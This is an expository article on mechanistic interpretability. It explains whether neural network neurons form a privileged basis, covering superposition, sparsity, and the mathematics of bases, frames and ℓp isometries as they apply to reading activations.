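# Whether a Neural Network's Neurons Form a Privileged Basis, and What Follows for Reading Its Activations

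## Neurons, directions and the choice of axes

A privileged basis is a set of axes that a neural network's architecture or training treats differently from rotated axes. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. A running network produces long lists of numbers, and understanding it requires breaking those lists into meaningful parts. Researchers can read each number separately or look for meaningful combinations of numbers. Reading each number separately makes sense only if the axes the network stores them in form a privileged basis.

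Researchers split a list of activations into parts for two reasons. The first is that they need to know what the parts are before they can understand the computation. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The engineer has the contents of memory but no variable names, and must work out which stretches of memory hold one variable before any line of the program makes sense. The second reason is size. If a list carries 100 independent yes-or-no properties, a person can inspect each property, but not each of the roughly 10^30 combinations.

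### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network computes in steps called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind of layer computes each output by multiplying each input by a weight, adding up the results, adding a constant called the bias, and passing the total through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights (1, −3) and bias 0.5, the input (2, 1) gives 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, while the input (2, 0) gives 2.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time to improve the network's final outputs.

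A layer outputs a list of d numbers, called its activation vector. The vector is a point in a d-dimensional space, the activation space, and each number gives the point's position along one axis. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector as the network stores it, so each neuron has its own axis, called a native axis.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, and their layout is slightly more involved. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a separate vector for each token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the bookkeeping. Every layer has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token by itself. Both add their results to a running sum, the residual stream:

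r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

Here r_i is the residual stream after layer i, a_i is what the attention block adds, m_i is what the MLP block adds, and r_0 is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network.

The MLP block is where a transformer has neurons in the strict sense. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

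MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The matrix W_in turns the vector x, a rescaled copy of the residual stream, into a longer vector. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each coordinate separately, and W_out brings the result back to the width of the stream. The outputs of σ are the MLP activations, and in a transformer the word "neuron" applies only to them. Each neuron has one row of W_in, which determines the inputs that switch it on, and one column of W_out, which it adds to the stream when it is on. The vector after W_out is the MLP output, which is easy to confuse with the MLP activations, but σ does not act on its coordinates separately.

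For a sense of scale, the smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates and 14,336 neurons in each MLP block. That makes 458,752 neurons. (Its MLP blocks are a gated variant of the formula above, but they too act coordinate by coordinate.)

### Directions, features and superposition

A direction is a unit vector in activation space. We read an activation vector along a direction by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. For example, reading (3, 1) along (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The native axes are also directions, so reading a neuron is a special case of reading along a direction. Only d of the infinitely many directions are native axes.

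A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that an interpreter wants to read off, such as the text being in French or a noun being plural. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so "cat plus car" qualifies as well as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any they don't understand yet. They loosely adopt the third, which counts properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admit that it is slightly circular. Most methods also assume that each feature has a direction and that an activation vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding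 AI from the Inside*, treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found features that lie on curves or spread over several dimensions.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The standard example, from Elhage, Hume and colleagues' *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), is a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They concede that cats' paws and car fronts could have something deep in common that people have missed, but think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things. Whether a neuron is called polysemantic therefore depends partly on which concepts the observer already has.

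In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a false reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the other two. ReLU discards the negative readings, and the false 0.31s do little harm so long as features rarely occur together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold far more features this way, because the number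 of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though the terms are often used interchangeably. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to more than one feature. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is a possible explanation. If every feature has a direction and there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must take part in more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, whose directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, yet a 45-degree rotation would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do that for five features in two dimensions, so the interpreter needs a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions, such as the one a sparse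 autoencoder learns. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and counting polysemantic neurons cannot establish it.

### Sparsity depends on the axes

A vector is sparse if few of its coordinates are nonzero. Interpretability researchers like sparse descriptions because they are short, with only a few active parts to list. But the number of nonzero coordinates depends on the axes. The vector (3, 0) has one nonzero coordinate. After a 45-degree rotation it becomes (3 cos 45°, 3 sin 45°), or about (2.12, 2.12), which has two. Its length is still 3, since 2.12² + 2.12² is about 9. Applying the same rotation to every vector in the space also preserves the distances and angles between them.

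The effect is far stronger in high dimensions. A random rotation spreads a vector over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its length in each. In a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, a vector that starts with a single nonzero entry of 3 ends up with thousands of entries of around 3/64, or 0.047. Calling an activation vector sparse therefore means little unless the axes are specified. A vector that is dense in its stored coordinates may also be sparse along rotated axes that nobody has tried, so dense neuron activations are poor evidence that no simple description exists.

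### Four meanings of "privileged"

Writers on the subject use "privileged" for at least four different things:

1. The architecture treats the axes specially.
2. The activations have unusual statistics along the axes.
3. The axes recur in independently trained networks.
4. Single axes match features that people can name.

None of these implies the next, and a good deal of confusion comes from taking evidence for one as evidence for another.

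Architectural privilege is the easiest to establish because it requires no data. The nonlinearity in an MLP block acts on one coordinate at a time, which singles out the native axes. For example, ReLU leaves the vector (0, 3) unchanged, but rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (−2.12, 2.12), and ReLU then sets the negative coordinate to zero. According to Elhage and colleagues, a transformer's MLP activations have this kind of privilege, while its token embeddings, residual stream and attention vectors do not.

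Architectural privilege and unusual statistics can occur separately. The usual measure of such statistics is kurtosis, which describes how often extreme values occur. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution and is higher when rare values are very large. Gurnee and colleagues measured it for the inputs to the nonlinearity in GPT-2 models, where every neuron has architectural privilege. Apart from a small minority, the neurons usually had a kurtosis of about 3 and no skew, like a Gaussian. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, where the architecture gives no obvious reason for any axis to stand out, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer. They suspect the main cause is Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately.

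Extreme values along an axis do not show that a second network, trained from a different random start, will have a matching axis. The second network's axes could have equally extreme values but carry different mixtures of features. An architecture that privileges certain axes does not guarantee that they will recur either. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the layers of an image classifier and found that retraining the later layers could not make up for the rotation, so the axes mattered. Yet when they paired the neurons of two separately trained networks as well as they could, the match was worse than between two untrained networks, except at the narrowest width. In language models, some neurons recur, but not many. Of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 model, Gurnee and colleagues found only 1,253 whose correlation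 with their best matches in four sister models exceeded a rotated baseline by more than 0.5. These neurons seem to be stable once they form, as *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of them still recur at later stages of training.

An axis can recur across networks without having a single clear meaning. Ten networks could each learn a neuron that responds to both cat heads and car fronts, and no single label would fit any of the ten. For this reason, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, separate the claim that axes recur from the claim that they are interpretable. One can test for recurrence without any notion of meaning, whereas a test for content needs an outside list of features to compare the axes with. In practice, though, the recurring GPT-2 neurons usually had clear interpretations, so recurrence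 is a decent guide to where to look first for interpretable neurons.

Polysemanticity does not settle whether an axis is privileged, although people often assume it does. De Varda and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several things and still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of all the neurons would. Suppose a neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.4 with plural nouns and 0.3 with French text, while random directions in the same layer have correlations of about 0.1 with either. That neuron is polysemantic, but its axis still tracks both features better than a random direction does.

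### What the choice decides

If the native axes are arbitrary, an interpreter learns no more from reading single neurons than from reading random directions. A team that wrote a description for each of the 14,336 neurons in one Llama layer would have learned as much by describing 14,336 random directions. If the axes are privileged, the risk is in ignoring them. Many standard tools compare networks with each other, or with brain recordings, using the distances between activation vectors. Rotation doesn't change these distances, so the tools can't detect whatever information the particular axes carry.

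The evidence so far suggests that a network's native axes are somewhat privileged, though how much may well differ between parts of the same transformer. In the residual streams of 12 language models, de Varda and colleagues found the native axes slightly but consistently better than random rotations, and well short of the best rotation they could find. The case for MLP neurons is stronger. Arora and colleagues traced model behaviour to sets of these neurons about as small as the sets of sparse-autoencoder features needed to account for the same behaviour. Using neurons also avoids having to train a dictionary, which would reproduce the activations only approximately.

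A researcher choosing axes can first settle what kind of basis or frame a decomposition uses, and whether it applies to activation vectors or to functions of the input. The next step is to check which changes of basis the architecture allows and whether training has favoured the native axes. The researcher can then examine when a sparse decomposition is unique, learn a dictionary, and run causal experiments that compare neurons with learned directions. The last step is to check how far the comparison with function spaces holds, since much of the mathematics comes from them.

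## Hamel bases, Schauder bases and overcomplete frames

Mathematicians use "basis" to mean several different things. The differences matter most in infinite-dimensional spaces, such as spaces of functions, and most of them disappear in an activation space, which is finite-dimensional. But people who write about neural networks borrow terms and theorems from both settings, so it helps to know what each term means and how much of it applies to an activation vector.

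### Hamel bases

A set of vectors is a Hamel basis of a space if every vector in the space can be written in exactly one way as a finite sum of their multiples. This is the ordinary basis taught in a first linear algebra course, and the longer name is used only in infinite dimensions. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, 2) form a Hamel basis of the plane, and the only way to write (1, 4) with them is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (−1, 2). The multipliers 2 and 1 are called the coefficients. All bases of a given space have the same number of vectors, called the dimension of the space.

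The restriction to finite sums becomes a problem in infinite dimensions. Take ℓ², the space of infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum, and let e_n be the list with a 1 in place n and zeros elsewhere. The list (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) belongs to ℓ², since the squares of its entries add up to about 1.64. But all its entries are nonzero, so no finite sum of multiples of the e_n equals it. *An Introduction to Frames* (Kovačević and Chebira, 2008) uses the same vectors to illustrate that a basis for infinite sums may not span the space with finite sums.

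A Hamel basis of ℓ² needs far more vectors than the e_n. It needs uncountably many, which means too many to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The same goes for every infinite-dimensional Banach space. A Banach space is a vector space with a norm (a measure of length) and no gaps, so that any sequence whose terms crowd ever closer together has a limit in the space. The proof supposes that there is a countable Hamel basis b_1, b_2, b_3, … and derives a contradiction:

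1. Let V_n be the set of all combinations of the first n basis vectors. Every vector uses only finitely many basis vectors, so it lies in some V_n, and the V_n together fill the space.
2. Each V_n has finite dimension, and a finite-dimensional subspace is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points.
3. No V_n contains a ball. If one did, subtracting the ball's centre would give a ball around zero inside V_n, and scaling that ball up would give the whole space, which has infinite dimension.
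4. By the Baire category theorem, countably many closed sets that contain no ball cannot fill a space without gaps.

The absence of gaps is essential here. The e_n are a countable Hamel basis for the space of lists with only finitely many nonzero entries, but that space has gaps, including one at (1, 1/2, 1/3, …).

Hamel coefficients in an infinite-dimensional Banach space are also useless as measurements, because all but finitely many of them are discontinuous, so a tiny change in the vector can change such a coefficient enormously. Suppose instead that infinitely many basis vectors b_1, b_2, b_3, …, each of length 1, had continuous coefficients. The vector b_1/2 + b_2/4 + b_3/8 + … would then have infinitely many nonzero coefficients (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), which is impossible because a Hamel expansion has only finitely many terms.

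### Schauder bases

A Schauder basis allows infinite sums. It is a sequence b_1, b_2, b_3, … such that every vector v equals a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + a_3 b_3 + … for exactly one list of coefficients. The equality means that the partial sums converge to v in the norm. The e_n are a Schauder basis of ℓ², and the coefficients of (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) are its entries.

Schauder coefficients, unlike Hamel coefficients, are always continuous in a Banach space. Bakić (2017), in *Notes on Frames*, proves this using the partial sums S_N(v), where S_N(v) is the sum of the first N terms of v's expansion. The hard step is to find one constant C such that S_N(v) is at most C times as long as v for every N and v. Bakić does this by treating the coefficient lists as a Banach space and showing that the map from lists to vectors has a continuous inverse. The nth term of the expansion is S_n(v) − S_(n−1)(v), so its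 length is at most 2C times the length of v. If the basis vectors have length 1 and C = 1, moving v by 0.01 moves each coefficient by at most 0.02.

The order of the sequence in a Schauder basis is part of the definition, because some infinite sums depend on the order of their terms. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to about 0.693, but the same terms in the order 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … sum to half of that. A Schauder basis is unconditional if every expansion converges in every order. Bakić lists several equivalent conditions, including that every expansion still converges after any change of signs, and that the sum of any selection of its terms converges. The second condition matters when explaining a vector by keeping some terms and dropping the rest, because with a conditional basis the sum of the remaining terms may not converge.

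Two classical systems of functions in L^p, the Haar system and the trigonometric system, show the difference. L^p is the space of functions f for which the integral of |f|^p is finite, and its norm is the pth root of that integral. The Haar system consists of step functions on the interval from 0 to 1: the constant 1, a function that is +1 on the left half and −1 on the right half, and squeezed copies of that step on each half, each quarter and so on. For example, a function with the values 4, 2, 5 and 5 on the four quarters is 4 times the constant, minus the large step, plus the step on the left half. The trigonometric system consists of the constant and the sines and cosines of x, 2x, 3x and so on.

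The Haar and trigonometric systems are both Schauder bases of L^p for every p strictly between 1 and infinity. The Haar system is unconditional for all these p, while the trigonometric system is unconditional only for p = 2. The trigonometric system is not a basis of L^1, because the Fourier series of some functions do not converge in the L^1 norm. The Haar system is still a Schauder basis of L^1, but it is not unconditional, because L^1 has no unconditional basis.

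Some Banach spaces have no Schauder basis. A space has none if it is too large for a countable set to approximate every point. Stefan Banach asked whether all other Banach spaces have one, and in 1973 Per Enflo published a counterexample. Every vector space does have a Hamel basis if one accepts the axiom of choice, but Hamel bases are less useful.

### Riesz bases, and readings that are not coefficients

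A Hilbert space is a Banach space whose lengths come from an inner product ⟨v, w⟩. For lists of real numbers, the inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which gives a reading along a direction. An orthonormal basis of a Hilbert space consists of unit vectors e_n at right angles to one another. It is always unconditional, and the coefficients of a vector v are the readings ⟨v, e_n⟩.

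A Riesz basis is the image of an orthonormal basis under an invertible linear map that is continuous in both directions. Its vectors need not be perpendicular, but its expansions are unique and stable. More precisely, there are positive constants A and B such that the squared length of any linear combination of the vectors lies between A times and B times the sum of its squared coefficients.

When basis vectors aren't perpendicular, though, a vector's readings along them generally differ from its coefficients. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (Morgenshtern and Bölcskei, 2018) works through the pair (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (3, 1) has readings of 3 and 2.83 along these two directions. Using the readings as coefficients gives 3 × (1, 0) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (5, 2). The correct coefficients are 2 and 1.41, which we find by reading (3, 1) along the dual basis, (1, −1) and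 (0, 1.41). Each dual vector has an inner product of 1 with its corresponding basis vector and 0 with the other. Learned directions are rarely perpendicular, so it is easy to mistake readings along them for coefficients.

### Frames

A frame gives up unique coefficients and keeps stability. Vectors f_1, f_2, … in a Hilbert space form a frame if there are constants A and B, with 0 < A ≤ B < ∞, such that every vector v satisfies

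A‖v‖² ≤ Σ|⟨v, f_k⟩|² ≤ B‖v‖²

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v and the sum runs over all the frame vectors. Duffin and Schaeffer introduced frames in 1952. The upper bound limits how large the readings can be relative to ‖v‖. The lower bound ensures that only the zero vector has all its readings equal to zero, so different vectors have different readings. If A = 0.01 and two vectors are a distance of 1 apart, applying the lower bound to their difference guarantees only that their lists of readings are at least 0.1 apart, so a little noise could confuse them. A frame is overcomplete if it has more vectors than a basis would need.

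Getting v back from its readings takes one more object, the frame operator S, which multiplies each frame vector by its reading and adds up the results:

Sv = Σ⟨v, f_k⟩ f_k

Taking the inner product of Sv with v gives the sum in the middle of the frame inequality. In finite dimensions this makes the best possible A and B the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its own special axes. Since A is positive, S has an inverse, and applying the inverse in the right place gives

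v = Σ⟨v, S⁻¹f_k⟩ f_k

The vectors S⁻¹f_k are the canonical dual frame, and the numbers ⟨v, S⁻¹f_k⟩ are the canonical coefficients of v. If A = B, the frame is tight, so S multiplies every vector by A and each dual vector is f_k/A.

Other coefficients also give v. An overcomplete frame in d dimensions has more than d vectors, so they are linearly dependent, which means some combination Σα_k f_k equals zero although the α_k are not all zero. We can add any multiple of the α_k to the coefficients of v without changing the sum. Of all the valid lists of coefficients, the canonical one has the smallest sum of squares, a result that Casazza and Lynch (2015), in *A Brief Introduction to Hilbert Space Frame Theory and Its Applications*, trace to Duffin and Schaeffer. The difference between the canonical list and any other valid list is perpendicular to the canonical list, so by Pythagoras's theorem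 the other list's sum of squares equals the canonical list's sum of squares plus that of the difference.

The dual frame isn't unique either. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei take the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), along which (3, 1) has the readings 3, 1 and 2. Multiplying these readings by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) respectively and adding the results gives (3, 1) without using the third reading. The triple (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0) also gives (3, 1), as do infinitely many others. Engineers like frames because of this redundancy. If the third reading is lost in transmission, the first triple still recovers the vector.

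### Three unit vectors at 120 degrees

The smallest interesting example has three unit vectors in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart:

f_1 = (0, 1), f_2 = (−0.87, −0.5), f_3 = (0.87, −0.5)

It is called the Mercedes-Benz frame, after the car badge. To find the frame bounds, we square the three readings of a vector (x, y) and add them. The readings are y, −0.87x − 0.5y and 0.87x − 0.5y. The first square contributes y² and the other two contribute 0.25y² each, for a total of 1.5y². The last two also contribute 0.75x² each, for a total of 1.5x², and their mixed terms cancel. The sum is therefore 3/2 times the squared length for every vector, so the frame is tight with A = B = 3/2. Each dual vector is two thirds of the corresponding frame vector.

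Now let v be f_1 itself. Its readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and two thirds of these are the canonical coefficients (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). But f_1 is already in the frame, so (1, 0, 0) works as well. Since f_1 + f_2 + f_3 = 0, adding the same number to all three coefficients changes nothing, and the valid lists are exactly those of the form (1 + t, t, t). Here are three of them:

| Coefficients of f_1 | Nonzero entries | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
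|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The canonical list has the smallest sum of squares, and the sparsest list has the smallest sum of absolute values. In this frame, taking any valid list and subtracting the mean of its three coefficients from each gives the canonical list, and subtracting the median gives the sparsest. The median is one of the three coefficients, so subtracting it always produces a zero, while subtracting the mean usually doesn't.

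If each frame vector stood for a feature, an interpreter would read the same activation differently depending on which list they used. With (1, 0, 0), only the first feature is present, while with (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), all three are involved, two of them negatively. Both lists reproduce the vector exactly, so an interpreter can't use reconstruction error to choose between them. To prefer the first, they have to assume that few features are active at once.

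Sparsity alone doesn't always determine a unique list of coefficients. The vector (1, 0) isn't a multiple of any of the three frame vectors, so it needs at least two of them. Three lists use exactly two: (0, −0.58, 0.58), (0.58, 0, 1.15) and (−0.58, −1.15, 0). The first has the smallest sum of absolute values, but it is no sparser than the others. Whether the sparsest list is unique depends on the dictionary and on how sparse the list is.

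No linear rule can produce the sparse coefficients, either. Such a rule would have to turn f_1 into (1, 0, 0), f_2 into (0, 1, 0) and f_3 into (0, 0, 1), and therefore their sum into (1, 1, 1). But their sum is the zero vector, which every linear rule turns into (0, 0, 0). The canonical coefficients are linear in v, which makes them easy to compute but also explains why they spread f_1 over the whole frame. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limitation by applying a nonlinearity to its coefficients.

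Projecting the three coordinate unit vectors of three-dimensional space onto the plane perpendicular to the diagonal (1, 1, 1) gives the same frame on a smaller scale. The projected vectors have length 0.82 and are 120 degrees apart. By Naimark's theorem, every frame with A = B = 1 is the orthogonal projection of an orthonormal basis of a larger space. This fits the picture of superposition well, with the overlapping feature directions as projections of perpendicular axes.

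### What is left in finite dimensions

In an activation space with d dimensions, most of these distinctions disappear, because Hamel, Schauder, unconditional and Riesz bases all consist of d linearly independent vectors, and any d such vectors form all four. A Schauder basis has unique coefficients, so its vectors are linearly independent and there are at most d of them. Its sums are therefore finite, which makes it a Hamel basis. Conversely, the coefficients of a Hamel basis vary continuously, because every linear function on a finite-dimensional space is continuous, and a sum of d terms is the same in any order.

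Casazza and Lynch show that a finite set of vectors in a finite-dimensional space is a frame exactly when it spans the space. For the upper bound, B can be the sum of the squared lengths of the frame vectors. For the lower bound, A can be the smallest sum of squared readings over all unit vectors v. In finite dimensions, some v attains this minimum. If the minimum were zero, that v would be perpendicular to every frame vector, and the set would not span the space. This argument fails in infinite dimensions. Linear combinations of the vectors e_1, e_2/2, e_3/3, … can approximate every vector in ℓ² as closely as we like, but the only nonzero reading of e_n is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no positive A works.

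If we keep only the first 100 of those vectors and the first 100 dimensions, we do get a frame, but its lower bound is 1/100², or 0.0001. We therefore learn very little from calling a finite dictionary a frame. Spanning sets still differ in redundancy, the number of vectors per dimension, and in stability, which the ratio B/A measures.

Both are easy to compute. A and B are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the d × d frame operator FFᵀ, where F is the matrix whose columns are the dictionary vectors. If A is zero, the dictionary doesn't span the space and cannot represent some activations. For unit vectors the eigenvalues add up to the number of vectors, so their average equals the redundancy. A dictionary of 65,536 unit vectors for a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates has a redundancy of 16, so A is at most 16 and B is at least 16. If A is far below 16, the dictionary covers some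 directions badly, and a unit vector in the worst of them has canonical coefficients whose squares add up to 1/A. This is the worst case over all directions, and a network's activations may seldom point that way.

Poor stability shows up as large coefficients that cancel. The unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.9998, 0.0175) are 1 degree apart. They form a basis, so the coefficients are unique, but B/A is about 13,000. The small vector (0, 0.01) has coefficients of −0.573 and 0.573, so noise of that size in the activations can change the coefficients by more than half a unit. If an interpreter drops the first term to see what the second contributes, the remaining vector is 57 times as long as the original. Unconditional convergence is automatic in finite dimensions, but it doesn't prevent large errors when terms are dropped.

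### Why none of these notions picks out the neurons

The native axes form an orthonormal basis of activation space, and so does every rotated copy of them. Bakić notes that if we number the vectors in any two orthonormal bases of a Hilbert space, the map taking each vector of one to the same-numbered vector of the other preserves all lengths and inner products. In activation space this map is a rotation. Any property we can express using only lengths and angles therefore holds equally for both bases.

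Any invertible linear map turns a basis into another basis and a frame into another frame. A rotation also preserves the frame bounds A and B. For example, rotating the three vectors of the Mercedes-Benz frame by 10 degrees gives another tight frame with A = B = 3/2, and the rotated copy of f_1 has the same coefficients in the new frame, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), as f_1 had in the original. So the fact that neurons form a basis, even an orthonormal one, is no reason to read them individually. Singling out one set of axes requires some structure that a rotation would change.

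### Norms that do fix the axes

A change of norm is enough. For a number p of at least 1, the ℓᵖ norm of a vector is

‖v‖_p = (|v_1|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p)

The ℓᵖ norm is ordinary length when p = 2 and the sum of the coordinates' absolute values when p = 1. Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The ℓ² norm is still 1, but the ℓ¹ norm rises from 1 to 1.41 and the ℓ⁴ norm falls from 1 to 0.84.

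An isometry is a map that leaves the norm of every vector unchanged. For p = 2, the linear isometries of activation space include all rotations. For any other p, they are only the maps that permute the coordinates and change some of their signs. McNicholl (2014), in *A note on the computable categoricity of l^p spaces*, states this theorem for infinite lists, where it covers the isometries that reach every vector. If the entries are complex numbers, factors of absolute value 1 replace the signs. *Isometries of the Vector p-Norms* gives the version for finite lists, which also holds for p = ∞, where the norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. In the plane, these maps are the eight symmetries of a square. The points with an ℓ¹ norm of 1 form a square standing on one corner, while the points with an ℓ² norm of 1 form a circle, which every rotation about its center leaves unchanged.

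The proof is short enough to give in full. Dalfollo-Daley, Delfín and colleagues (2026), in *Restricted isometries in finite-dimensional $\ell^p$-spaces*, base it on an equation that holds, for p ≠ 2, exactly when two vectors v and w have no nonzero coordinate in common:

‖v + w‖_p^p + ‖v − w‖_p^p = 2‖v‖_p^p + 2‖w‖_p^p

If both vectors have the entry 1 in some coordinate, that coordinate contributes 2^p to the left side and 4 to the right. The left side is too small for p = 1 and too large for p = 4, where it is 16. For a given p, the error has the same sign in every coordinate where both vectors are nonzero, so the errors cannot cancel. For p = 2 the two sides are always equal, so the equation cannot be used to tell whether the vectors overlap.

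A linear isometry leaves every norm in this equation unchanged, so vectors that share no nonzero coordinate still share none afterwards. The images of the d axis vectors therefore have separate, nonempty sets of nonzero coordinates. Since there are only d coordinates, each image has exactly one nonzero coordinate, which is 1 or −1 because the image has norm 1.

An isometry into a larger space can spread one coordinate across several. Dalfollo-Daley and colleagues describe all the possibilities, including maps that send some coordinates to zero. For p = 1, the map from (x, y) to (x/2, x/2, y) preserves the norm and splits the first coordinate in two, but x and y still occupy different coordinates.

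Banach listed these isometries in a 1932 book. According to *On the structure of isometries between noncommutative Lp spaces*, he noticed the key fact about separate coordinates but did not prove the classification, while McNicholl describes the book's proofs as sketchy. Lamperti extended the result to general L^p spaces in *On the isometries of certain function-spaces* (1958). *Isomorphisms of Algebras of Convolution Operators* (2018) points out that Lamperti's version needs some repair, then proves a corrected theorem for surjective isometries. These problems do not affect the finite case, where the argument above is enough.

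A norm can determine the axes without making them computable. For each computable p ≠ 2, McNicholl constructs a set of vectors that generates the infinite-dimensional ℓᵖ. A program can calculate the norm of any combination of these vectors with rational coefficients, to any desired accuracy, but no program can calculate where one particular axis lies. This problem doesn't arise in ℓ², where any orthonormal basis can serve as the axes. The construction needs infinitely many coordinates, so it doesn't hinder work on activation vectors, which have finitely many.

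A more practical problem is circularity, because anyone who measures activations with an ℓ¹ norm has already chosen the axes. The norm favours the native axes only because we calculate it from the native coordinates. If we rotated the coordinates before adding up their absolute values, the norm would favour the rotated axes just as strongly. Evidence that the native axes are privileged has to come from the network's architecture or its training.

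## Deciding whether to decompose activation vectors or functions of the input

We can decompose two kinds of vector from a layer of a network. Suppose we run the network on many inputs and record one layer's activations in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each row is an activation vector, a point in d-dimensional activation space. Each column lists one neuron's activations across all the inputs, so it is a function of the input. Rows and columns belong to different spaces, and a theorem about one often doesn't apply to the other.

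### Rows and columns of the activation table

The columns belong to L²(μ), the space of functions of the input whose square has a finite average over the data distribution μ. The inner product of two functions f and g is the average of f(x)g(x) over inputs drawn from μ. If μ covers infinitely many inputs, L²(μ) has infinite dimension, but the d columns of a layer span a subspace of at most d dimensions.

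Neuroscientists use both views. Some study the columns, which they call tuning curves because each describes how one neuron's response varies with the stimulus. Others study the distances between rows. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that the tuning curves determine all the distances, but different sets of tuning curves can produce the same distances. For example, if two neurons respond to an edge at angle θ with cos θ and sin θ, the rows form a circle. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees changes the responses to cos(θ + 45°) and sin(θ + 45°). The rows still form the same circle and the distances between them don't change, but each neuron now responds most strongly to a different angle.

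For the general case, let T be the table and Q a rotation matrix. Rotating every row turns T into TQ, and each column of TQ is a weighted sum of the columns of T. We can undo the rotation, so the old columns are also weighted sums of the new ones, and both sets span the same functions. A linear readout can therefore compute the same quantities from the new neurons as from the old ones, using different weights. Rotation preserves the inner products between rows, but those between columns can change, because TᵀT becomes QᵀTᵀTQ.

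A learned dictionary decomposes the rows and columns of T together. It approximates T by a product CD, where the rows of D are the dictionary vectors and C holds the coefficients. With a million tokens, 4,096 residual coordinates and 65,536 dictionary vectors, C is 1,000,000 × 65,536 and D is 65,536 × 4,096. Each row of T is roughly a weighted sum of dictionary vectors, and each column of T is roughly a weighted sum of the columns of C, which are functions of the input. People who label a dictionary vector by looking at the inputs with the largest coefficients are reading a column of C.

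Which view to take depends on the question. To explain what a network represents on a particular input, we decompose that input's row. To find out what the next layer could read from this one, we look at the span of the columns. The second question requires a data distribution, because two columns can be orthogonal on one set of inputs and identical on another.

### Two ReLU neurons and their rotation

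Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], with distribution μ, and let a layer have two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). For every x, at least one of the neurons is zero, so their product is always zero and they are orthogonal as functions of x in L²(μ). Each has an average square of 1/6.

Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives these two functions:

(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))/√2 = x/√2

(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))/√2 = |x|/√2

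The rotated functions span the same functions as before, are still orthogonal, and still have average squares of 1/6. The distances between rows are unchanged. For example, the inputs 0.6 and −0.6 originally have the rows (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), which are 0.85 apart. After the rotation, the rows are (0.42, 0.42) and (−0.42, 0.42), which are also 0.85 apart. But the rotated functions are no longer sparse, because both are nonzero everywhere except at x = 0.

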